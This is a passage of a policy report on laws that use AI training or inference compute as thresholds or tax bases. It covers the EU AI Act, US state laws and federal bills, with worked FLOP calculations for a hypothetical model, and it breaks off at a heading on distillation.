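# Rules that set obligations or charges for AI services by computing power, and how they count inference

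## Training, inference and the two ways a rule can use compute

In AI, compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to do a job. Since 2023 governments have used it to decide which AI developers have safety duties. More recently, legislators and policy researchers have proposed charging AI services according to how much they run. The duties mostly depend on training compute, the arithmetic used to make a model. The charges would depend on inference compute, the arithmetic used to run it, or on a stand-in such as the text a service sells or the electricity a data centre draws. Training and inference have become harder to tell apart because developers now run a model a great deal while they are still making it.

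### Compute, tokens and parameters

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a rate in FLOP/s, or operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for the same week, and more in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed. Rules use both units. The US executive order of 2023, since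 revoked, had one reporting threshold for the total operations used in training and another for the speed of a computing cluster.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it using its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). The arithmetic needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model of the same total size that used every parameter would need over twenty times as much.

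### Where inference happens in the life of a model

Making a model starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters step by step so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Each step has a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The forward pass uses the same kind of arithmetic as inference, but people count the whole step as training without much argument, because the text already exists and the model writes nothing that anyone keeps. Inference in the ordinary sense happens earlier, when a developer has an existing model write some of the training text. *Recital 111* (on the AI Act Service Desk), one of the explanatory passages that accompany the EU's AI Act, counts this "synthetic data generation" towards training compute.

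Post-training comes next and uses a lot of inference. Some of it is fine-tuning on prepared examples, which works much like pre-training. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own training material. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the developer draws a batch of tasks, the current model writes several attempts at each, called rollouts, and a checker or another model scores them. The scores determine how the parameters change, and the changed model then writes the next batch of attempts. With the invented but plausible numbers of 500 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 4,000 tokens an attempt, the model writes 32 million tokens for a single update, using the same software that serves customers. When a second model does the scoring, as *SortedRL* (2026)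 describes, the scoring is also inference.

Reinforcement learning can spend much of its time on inference, because the model has to generate the outputs it learns from, called rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues found in their own tests that rollouts took 49% of the time of an average step, and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an account of two small models trained to reason in Cantonese, reports the computing time for the whole project. The main reinforcement stage used 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), or 2,472 with the failed attempts. All the other stages together used 327, though the project built on models that someone else had already pre-trained. Generation took 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger.

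These figures are shares of time, but a rule written in FLOP needs shares of operations. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory, a bottleneck that *SortedRL* also reports, and it does no arithmetic while it waits. A phase that takes 80% of the time may therefore account for much less than 80% of the FLOP. The figures still show that inference is a large part of reinforcement learning, and that its size depends on how long the model's outputs are allowed to be.

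The last stage is serving, when a provider runs the finished model for users. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a widely used service produces a great many answers. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference, which for a model of that size means roughly one token. Generating a trillion tokens would therefore take about as much compute as the training run. A service with 100 million users, each drawing 1,000 tokens a day, would generate that many in ten days. Pistillo and colleagues write that for widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

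Reasoning modes also make the amount of compute used for each answer variable. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, often in tokens the user never sees, and many services let the customer choose how much of this the model does. More steps use more compute and often produce a better answer. Ruiloba Portilla compared two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort and found that scores usually rose with the setting, although in a wider set of models the gains shrank and eventually stopped as the number of tokens grew. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord finds from OpenAI's benchmark results that a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Changing the effort setting doesn't change the model's parameters,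 so two services can run the same model, with the same training compute, and differ in what they can do.

### Compute as a trigger and compute as a measure

A rule can use compute as a trigger, a threshold for who owes a duty such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The duty stays the same however much the model is later used. For example, under *Article 51*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

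A rule can also use compute as a measure, so that the amount owed grows with use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one example, a bill led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas that would put an excise tax on AI tokens. Most such proposals count a proxy for compute, because outsiders can't easily observe compute itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax along with taxes on data-centre electricity, cloud computing and the revenue of AI companies. These proxies track compute only loosely. For example, a flat tax per token would charge the same for a token from a model with 5 billion active parameters as for one from a model with 100 billion, although the second takes about twenty times as much arithmetic.

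The difference between a threshold and a per-unit charge matters most when the count is wrong. A developer that overstates its compute by 30% is unaffected if its model is at a tenth of the threshold, but under a per-unit charge it overpays by 30% every month. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method of measuring training compute was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and would soon make small discrepancies unimportant. That reasoning is fair for a threshold, except when a model is close to it, but it doesn't apply to a per-unit charge.

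A developer can count the compute used in a training run once, but a charge on use requires a new count every billing period. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over more users, whereas each user adds further inference costs. A rule triggered by training compute naturally applies to the developer, but a charge on use may fall on a provider that rents out someone else's model and has no record of how it was trained.

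A legislator could combine the two in a trigger based on serving, such as a duty for any service whose inference passes some monthly total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no obligations attached to inference in the EU Act, the revoked US order or the UK's emerging code of practice. That seems right for serving but too strong for inference in general, because the EU's count already includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which requires running a model.

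### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler's case for training-compute thresholds is partly an explanation of why rules that already existed or were about to take effect made sense. Much of their argument concerns timing. A developer knows the size of its model and the amount of data before training starts, and has every reason to calculate the compute in advance because it has to pay for it. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Most alternative measures come too late for that, since a model's abilities can't be tested until it has been trained and its number of users isn't known until after release.

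The other attraction was that large training runs are expensive. By their estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a chip rental price they called optimistic. A threshold at that level leaves out universities and small companies without a written exemption. It is also awkward to evade, because a developer who uses less training compute with the same methods gets a worse model. The cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm roughly how much computation they did without seeing the model's design.

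Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on a connection between training compute and risk. Researchers had found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which more training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler conceded that each of these links was imperfect and called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore proposed using the threshold as an initial filter to select models for closer assessment, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs. Sara Hooker, a critic of thresholds whose argument Ansari summarises, replied that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not rise steadily with compute. This is a serious objection to a rule that relies on the threshold alone, but it has less force against an initial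 filter, which can tolerate a fair number of mistakes if a better assessment follows.

Their advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They gave it partly because later fine-tuning used so little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. A year later, Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. It put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and recommended that regulators instead count by default all computation that contributes directly to changes in a deployed model's parameters. The study also said that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, and that the boundary between training and deployment was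 "rapidly dissolving". It still kept the threshold as a way of finding the ten or twenty most advanced models.

That verdict on the original case seems about right. Training compute is still expensive, and a developer can still estimate it in advance. But it no longer settles how capable a system will be in use, since that now depends partly on an effort setting that a customer may choose months after training ends.

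### A model to count with

The worked examples below all use one hypothetical language model with 100 billion active parameters, a round number that makes the arithmetic easy to check by hand. Its total number of parameters could be several times larger without much changing the computation it does per token. The examples also use the same two queries throughout, so when two counting methods give different totals, the difference comes from the method.

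Whoever applies a rule must first find which thresholds cover the service, then decide how much of the inference done during training counts toward the training total. The next step is to count the compute used by one query. This is harder when a model reasons at length, makes several attempts, or works as an agent that calls itself repeatedly to finish one request. A legislator drafting a rule must also decide where to set a threshold when inference can raise a model's ability, how to define a taxable token, and whether revenue, electricity or data centres would make a better tax base. Someone then has to check the figures, usually from outside the company that supplied them.

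## Finding which compute thresholds apply to a service

Every compute threshold now in force for AI developers depends on training compute. To find out which rules apply to its service, a company first needs to know the model's total training compute. It then needs to know who trained the model, how much revenue that developer has, and where the model is offered.

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the developer trained the illustrative model, which has 100 billion active parameters, on 20 trillion tokens (an invented but plausible number), the total would be 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly above the EU's higher threshold and about an eighth of the 10^26 used in California. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 167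 trillion tokens.

The table gives the enacted rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Compute trigger | Who has the duties | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Provider of the model | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
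| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Provider of the model | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
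| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Follows California's pattern | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | AI business operators | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
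| US outbound investment rule | More than 10^25 FLOP for a ban, 10^23 for notice | US investors in Chinese AI companies | Avoid or notify certain transactions | In force since January 2025 |

### The two European figures

The EU's lower figure helps to decide whether a model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act gives no number for this, but under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only an indication, so a model that can only play chess does not qualify, however much compute its training used. Training the illustrative model used 120 times the figure, and the model can do many things, so its provider must meet at least the documentation duties.

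The 10^25 presumption puts a general-purpose model in the Act's category of "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run can therefore have to notify the Commission before the run finishes.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that a provider above the threshold may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. The provider of the illustrative model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, could make this argument but would still have to give notice. The counting method also matters for this model, because leaving out a fifth of its total compute would put it below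 the threshold.

### How the American states combine compute and revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

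A company's revenue matters only if it crosses the compute threshold. A group with $50 billion in revenue whose largest training run used 8 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the Act. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has the basic duties. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If the start-up had belonged to a high-revenue parent company, it would have been a large frontier developer from the start. The revenue can come from any business, even one unrelated to AI.

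Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must review the framework every year and send the state summaries of any risk assessments of their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The law requires developers to explain their safeguards but sets no standard for how good those safeguards must be, according to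 the Assembly analysis.

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act describe two different versions. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the bill as the legislature first passed it. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and had more than $100 million in computing costs, as well as models made from them by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can already register with the state.

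The change matters to developers near the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. At that price, the old cost test would have put the effective threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper. A proposed Arizona bill, HB 4098, copied the older test, so developers may yet have to calculate both compute and cost.

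Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The Illinois law uses California's category of "large frontier developer", so a company that has worked out its position in California has probably worked it out for Illinois too, though the definitions in the Illinois statute determine whether that law applies.

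The state laws overlap a good deal in substance, but their reporting deadlines differ. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident with the deadlines in California and the EU's code of practice, which vary with severity. From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same serious incident in New York twelve days before its ordinary deadline in California.

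### South Korea and the federal rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The legislature left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and added conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A business responsible for a system that meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life. It must also monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. These duties have no revenue test, so they would apply to a small company with a very large model if it met the other conditions.

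The United States has no federal threshold of this kind in force. It had one from October 2023 to January 2025 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report those capable of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, which is fast enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that these figures were meant to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order, but the state laws still use its figure of 10^26.

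The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export-control rule of January 2025, also used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). This use was even shorter-lived, as the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which is still in force, applies to investors. It prohibits certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Investors must also notify the Treasury of certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The rule would normally affect a company running an AI service only when it raises money, but it can matter much more than SB 53 to a Chinese developer seeking American capital.

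### What a company owes when it only serves a model

Many AI services run on a model that someone else trained. The company offering the service may rent access from the developer, or download an open model's parameters and run them on its own chips. US state compute laws place very few obligations on such a company. CSIS finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

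The company's position is harder to judge once it fine-tunes the model. California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is still above the 10^26 threshold after a little fine-tuning. But a frontier developer is defined as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass that threshold. On the natural reading, a company that used 10^22 operations to fine-tune the model has not itself used 10^26, so the fine-tuning does not make it a frontier developer.

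The EU reaches a similar result in a different way. The duties in the table fall on the provider that places the model on the market, not on a company that only builds a service on it. Such a company can become a provider by modifying the model heavily, and the Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the original training compute. For the illustrative model, that would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the guidelines also treat a company as the model's provider when it builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU. The company must then provide documentation for a model it did not train, and it may have no record of the training compute.

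South Korea's Act is worded more broadly still. It applies to "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and those that offer products or services built on another firm's AI. A company that serves another firm's model there may therefore have safety duties as well as the developer, at least if the model is over the 10^26 threshold.

A serving company may still have legal duties even if no compute threshold applies to it. Utah and Texas, for example, regulate particular uses of AI without reference to FLOP, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, and the EU Act has separate rules for AI systems based on what they do.

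### Whether any duty grows with inference

Ansari's finding about the EU Act extends in one sense to every law in the table, since no enacted duty becomes heavier as a service uses more FLOP to answer its users. If the illustrative model has 100 million users who each draw 1,000 tokens a day, the service uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, at about two operations per active parameter per token. After 600 days, serving has used as much compute as training did, and passing that point has no effect under any of these laws.

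Use still affects duties in other ways. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly small model could therefore be subject to the systemic-risk duties partly because it was popular. South Korea requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative if they meet any one of its tests, which include averaging a million daily users in the country.

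The revenue test in the American states has a similar effect, since a frontier developer that sells more inference may pass $500 million in revenue and take on the duties of a large frontier developer. California also requires summaries of risk from internal use, which concern inference more directly because using a model internally means running it. But the summaries are due at the same interval whether the developer runs ten copies of the model or a million.

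The laws regulate the running of models, and some set obligations based on the size of a business or its audience. None of them measures the compute involved, so a provider can comply with all of them without counting the FLOP it uses to serve customers.

### Bills before Congress

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, S. 4825, would use training compute to decide who pays a tax. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines "AI services" as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company that does this and has more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from the AI businesses the bill covers would have to pay the tax by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury 50% of its equity. A company with 100 million shares outstanding would have to issue another 100 million, since issuing 50 million would give the government only a third.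 If it later issued 10 million more to employees or investors, it would owe the government another 10 million.

The bill would take the same proportion of equity from every company that meets its tests, even if one answered a thousand times as many queries as another. In that respect it is much closer to SB 53 than to a tax on tokens, although meeting its tests would have far more drastic consequences.

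The bill would also cover companies that the state laws do not. The words "distribution, or sale" cover a firm that sells a model it did not train. It is less clear whether they cover a firm that sells only the model's answers, but the bill might still apply to such a firm because it separately covers businesses engaged in activities related to AI data centres. A data centre can qualify regardless of training compute, for example if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and uses liquid cooling.

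Another difference is that the Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year for improvements in training methods, so that it stayed equivalent to 10^25 operations at the time of enactment. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate the threshold would fall to about 4 × 10^24 after a year, and a model that had been well below it could end up above it without any further training.

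Three other federal texts come up in discussions of frontier AI, and it is less clear that they use compute at all. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released one of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft for comment ahead of a formal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It matters for the thresholds because another provision would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed that provision, it could displace laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, whether or not the Act set a compute threshold of its own.

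Part of the draft became a bill in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) relays the sponsors' summary, which mentions tiers based on developer size and a focus on "the most advanced models". It is unclear from this summary whether the bill identifies those models by compute, as the states do, or by some other test. The word "frontier" alone is not enough reason to assume that the 10^26 figure applies to the draft or the bill.

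The third text, H.R. 8516, is easier to set aside because its table of contents has no section on compute thresholds or duties for frontier developers. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" depends on the kind of algorithm involved and includes no minimum amount of computation. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), with Obernolte in April. It covers technical standards, research infrastructure, government procurement, whistleblowers and deepfakes, among many other subjects.

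Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. A company planning for next year has no federal threshold to work with yet.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This complicates the state laws. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits the result largely to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes post-training. The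 clarification answers the most obvious objection, that Anthropic had counted only pre-training while California also counts reinforcement learning.

Kaplan said "most," so some models may be above the threshold, but he did not specify which. Commenters on LessWrong have tried to work out which models exceed 10^26, but these are guesses. Kaplan's statement also doesn't show how the company treats every item that a regulator might count. For example, a developer may build several releases on one base model. If the base took 7 × 10^25 operations and each of two successive upgrades took 2 × 10^25, the second upgrade brings the cumulative total to 1.1 × 10^26, although no single stage reached the threshold.

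A developer's largest training run can determine whether California's SB 53 applies to it. Suppose a company with ample revenue releases six models in a year, one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and five with 4 × 10^25 each. The large model makes the company a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. Without that model, SB 53 would not apply to the company at all. SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reporting only for frontier models, so neither duty covers the other five releases, even if one of them is the most capable model on the market for some dangerous task.

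In the EU, all six models would be over the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply to each. Knowing that a model used less than 10^26 is therefore little help in determining its position there, because the EU threshold is a tenth of that. Kaplan's statement doesn't establish whether any particular Claude model used less than 10^25.

More efficient algorithms have made models less likely to cross compute thresholds, a problem few people expected. If algorithms have improved since the executive order of October 2023 at the pace Pistillo and colleagues cite, a result that took 10^26 operations then would take about 6 × 10^24 now. Earlier forecasts were that thresholds would cover more models over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that SB 53 might gradually cover too many developers as computing advanced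 and more models crossed its threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Those forecasts may still come true, since Kaplan speaks for one company and compute budgets continue to grow.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn record, added that some powerful models might not be covered. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. It did not mention frontier models that fall below the threshold, the case Kaplan describes.

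California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which bears on outside verification. An official who relied on those estimates might have placed several models above 10^26 that were below it.

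California may also come to rely less on the 10^26 threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommends mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Until the legislature acts on these proposals, a developer's duties in California still depend on whether it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26.

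## Deciding which inference counts as training

A developer can move a model across a compute threshold just by changing which computation it counts. Much of the work of making a modern model is inference, in which models write training text, attempt problems and grade the attempts. California and New York each address what to count in a sentence or so of statute, while the EU has a detailed annex.

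In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to count, for the 10^25 test, all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It lists some items to include and others that providers may leave out. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

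The guidelines don't bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently will probably have to defend its method.

The Commission has probably not revised its guidelines on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the 10^23 test from the guidelines of 18 July 2025, so the 2026 dates are probably errors.

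The table shows how each item fares. "Probably" marks a reading of general wording where the text doesn't name the item.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, 10^25 test | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Updating the model on its rollouts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the rollouts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Running a model that scores them | Probably counts | Probably counts |
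| Training the scoring model | Left out | Unclear |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | Unclear |
| Writing public synthetic data | Left out | Unclear |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Left out | Probably left out |
| Running the teacher for the student | Probably counts | Unclear |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Left out if purely diagnostic | Probably left out |
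| Failed experiments | Left out if only people learned from them | Probably left out |

### A model close to the European threshold

Suppose the developer of the illustrative model, which has 100 billion active parameters, pre-trains it on 10 trillion tokens, half as many as in the earlier example. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model then generates 6 trillion tokens of rollouts, and training on each token once takes another 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the rollouts requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, and adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

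| Step | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Training on 6 trillion rollout tokens | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating those tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

The model is 4% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk if the compute used for generation is excluded, and 8% above if it is included. The developer did the same work in both cases, so whether the presumption of systemic risk applies depends only on the counting rule.

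Generation makes up a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute here because the developer trains on every rollout exactly once. If the developer trained on only a tenth of the generated tokens, each token kept would require 20 operations per parameter for generation, including the nine tokens rejected, and six for training, so generation would be 77% of the total. A rule that excluded generation would therefore omit most of the compute in a project that trains on only a small share of what it generates.

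The Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. In the example, the true total of 1.08 × 10^25 is within that margin, at 12.5% above 9.6 × 10^24. The developer probably still could not rely on the margin to leave out generation. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult to get, for instance before training has finished, and a developer that knows how many tokens it generated does not have that difficulty. The developer must also document its assumptions and, if it notifies the Commission, report the total to two significant figures, which here would be 1.1 × 10^25.

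### Rollouts, scores and synthetic data

The annex doesn't mention rollouts, so the case for counting them rests on the general rule about capabilities and a passage about synthetic data. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that the public can't access, the European Commission wants it to count the forward passes that produced the data. Rollouts fit that description, because a model wrote them and the developer trains on them. The general rule seems to cover rollouts even if a developer argues that "synthetic data" means a finished dataset and that rollouts are a passing stage of an algorithm. The rule covers everything that contributed to capabilities, and reinforcement learning can't proceed without rollouts to learn from.

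It is less certain whether the compute used for scoring counts. Developers may leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the Commission's example of reward models, which score outputs, but this exclusion covers only their training. Running a reward model over millions of rollouts contributes to the main model's capabilities, so the general rule probably covers it. If a scoring model the size of the illustrative one processed all 6 trillion tokens once, it would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. A program that checks mathematical answers would add almost nothing.

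Generating synthetic data for pre-training can also take a lot of compute. In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, and called this an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, produced the data. The Commission's wording covers forward passes no matter who runs them, but a developer that buys text from another company's model knows only how many tokens it bought. It would have to guess the model's number of active parameters, and if the guess were off by a factor of three, the compute counted for that text would be off by the same factor.

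Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text, which is a sensible reason for text collected from the web. Read literally, the exemption would also let the developer in the example remove 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP from the count and drop back below the threshold by publishing its own 6 trillion rollout tokens. A regulator would have good grounds for refusing the exemption in such cases, because the developer knows where the data came from.

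### Discarded work and evaluation

The computing power used to generate discarded outputs counts if the developer needed them to find the ones it trained on. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws the results away, none of the computing power counts, because the only benefit was what the staff learned. Exploratory research that leads to a better training method is exempt for the same reason.

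The annex doesn't deal with a training run that crashes or goes wrong and restarts from an earlier save. The lost steps contributed nothing to the final parameters, so the exemption for lessons learned by people seems to apply. These losses can be large, and in the Cantonese project described earlier, failed attempts made up about 31% of the chip time used for the main reinforcement stage.

Evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are exempt as long as they are purely diagnostic. A developer that tests a finished model for dangerous knowledge does not have to count the tests, however long they run. The exemption is sensible because counting tests would give a developer near the threshold a reason to do fewer of them. It becomes doubtful once the results go back into training. If the developer fine-tunes the model on its red-teaming transcripts, the transcripts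 become private synthetic data, and the forward passes that produced them probably count. Using test scores to choose between saved versions of a model is harder to classify, because the tests improve the product without changing any parameter.

### Distillation

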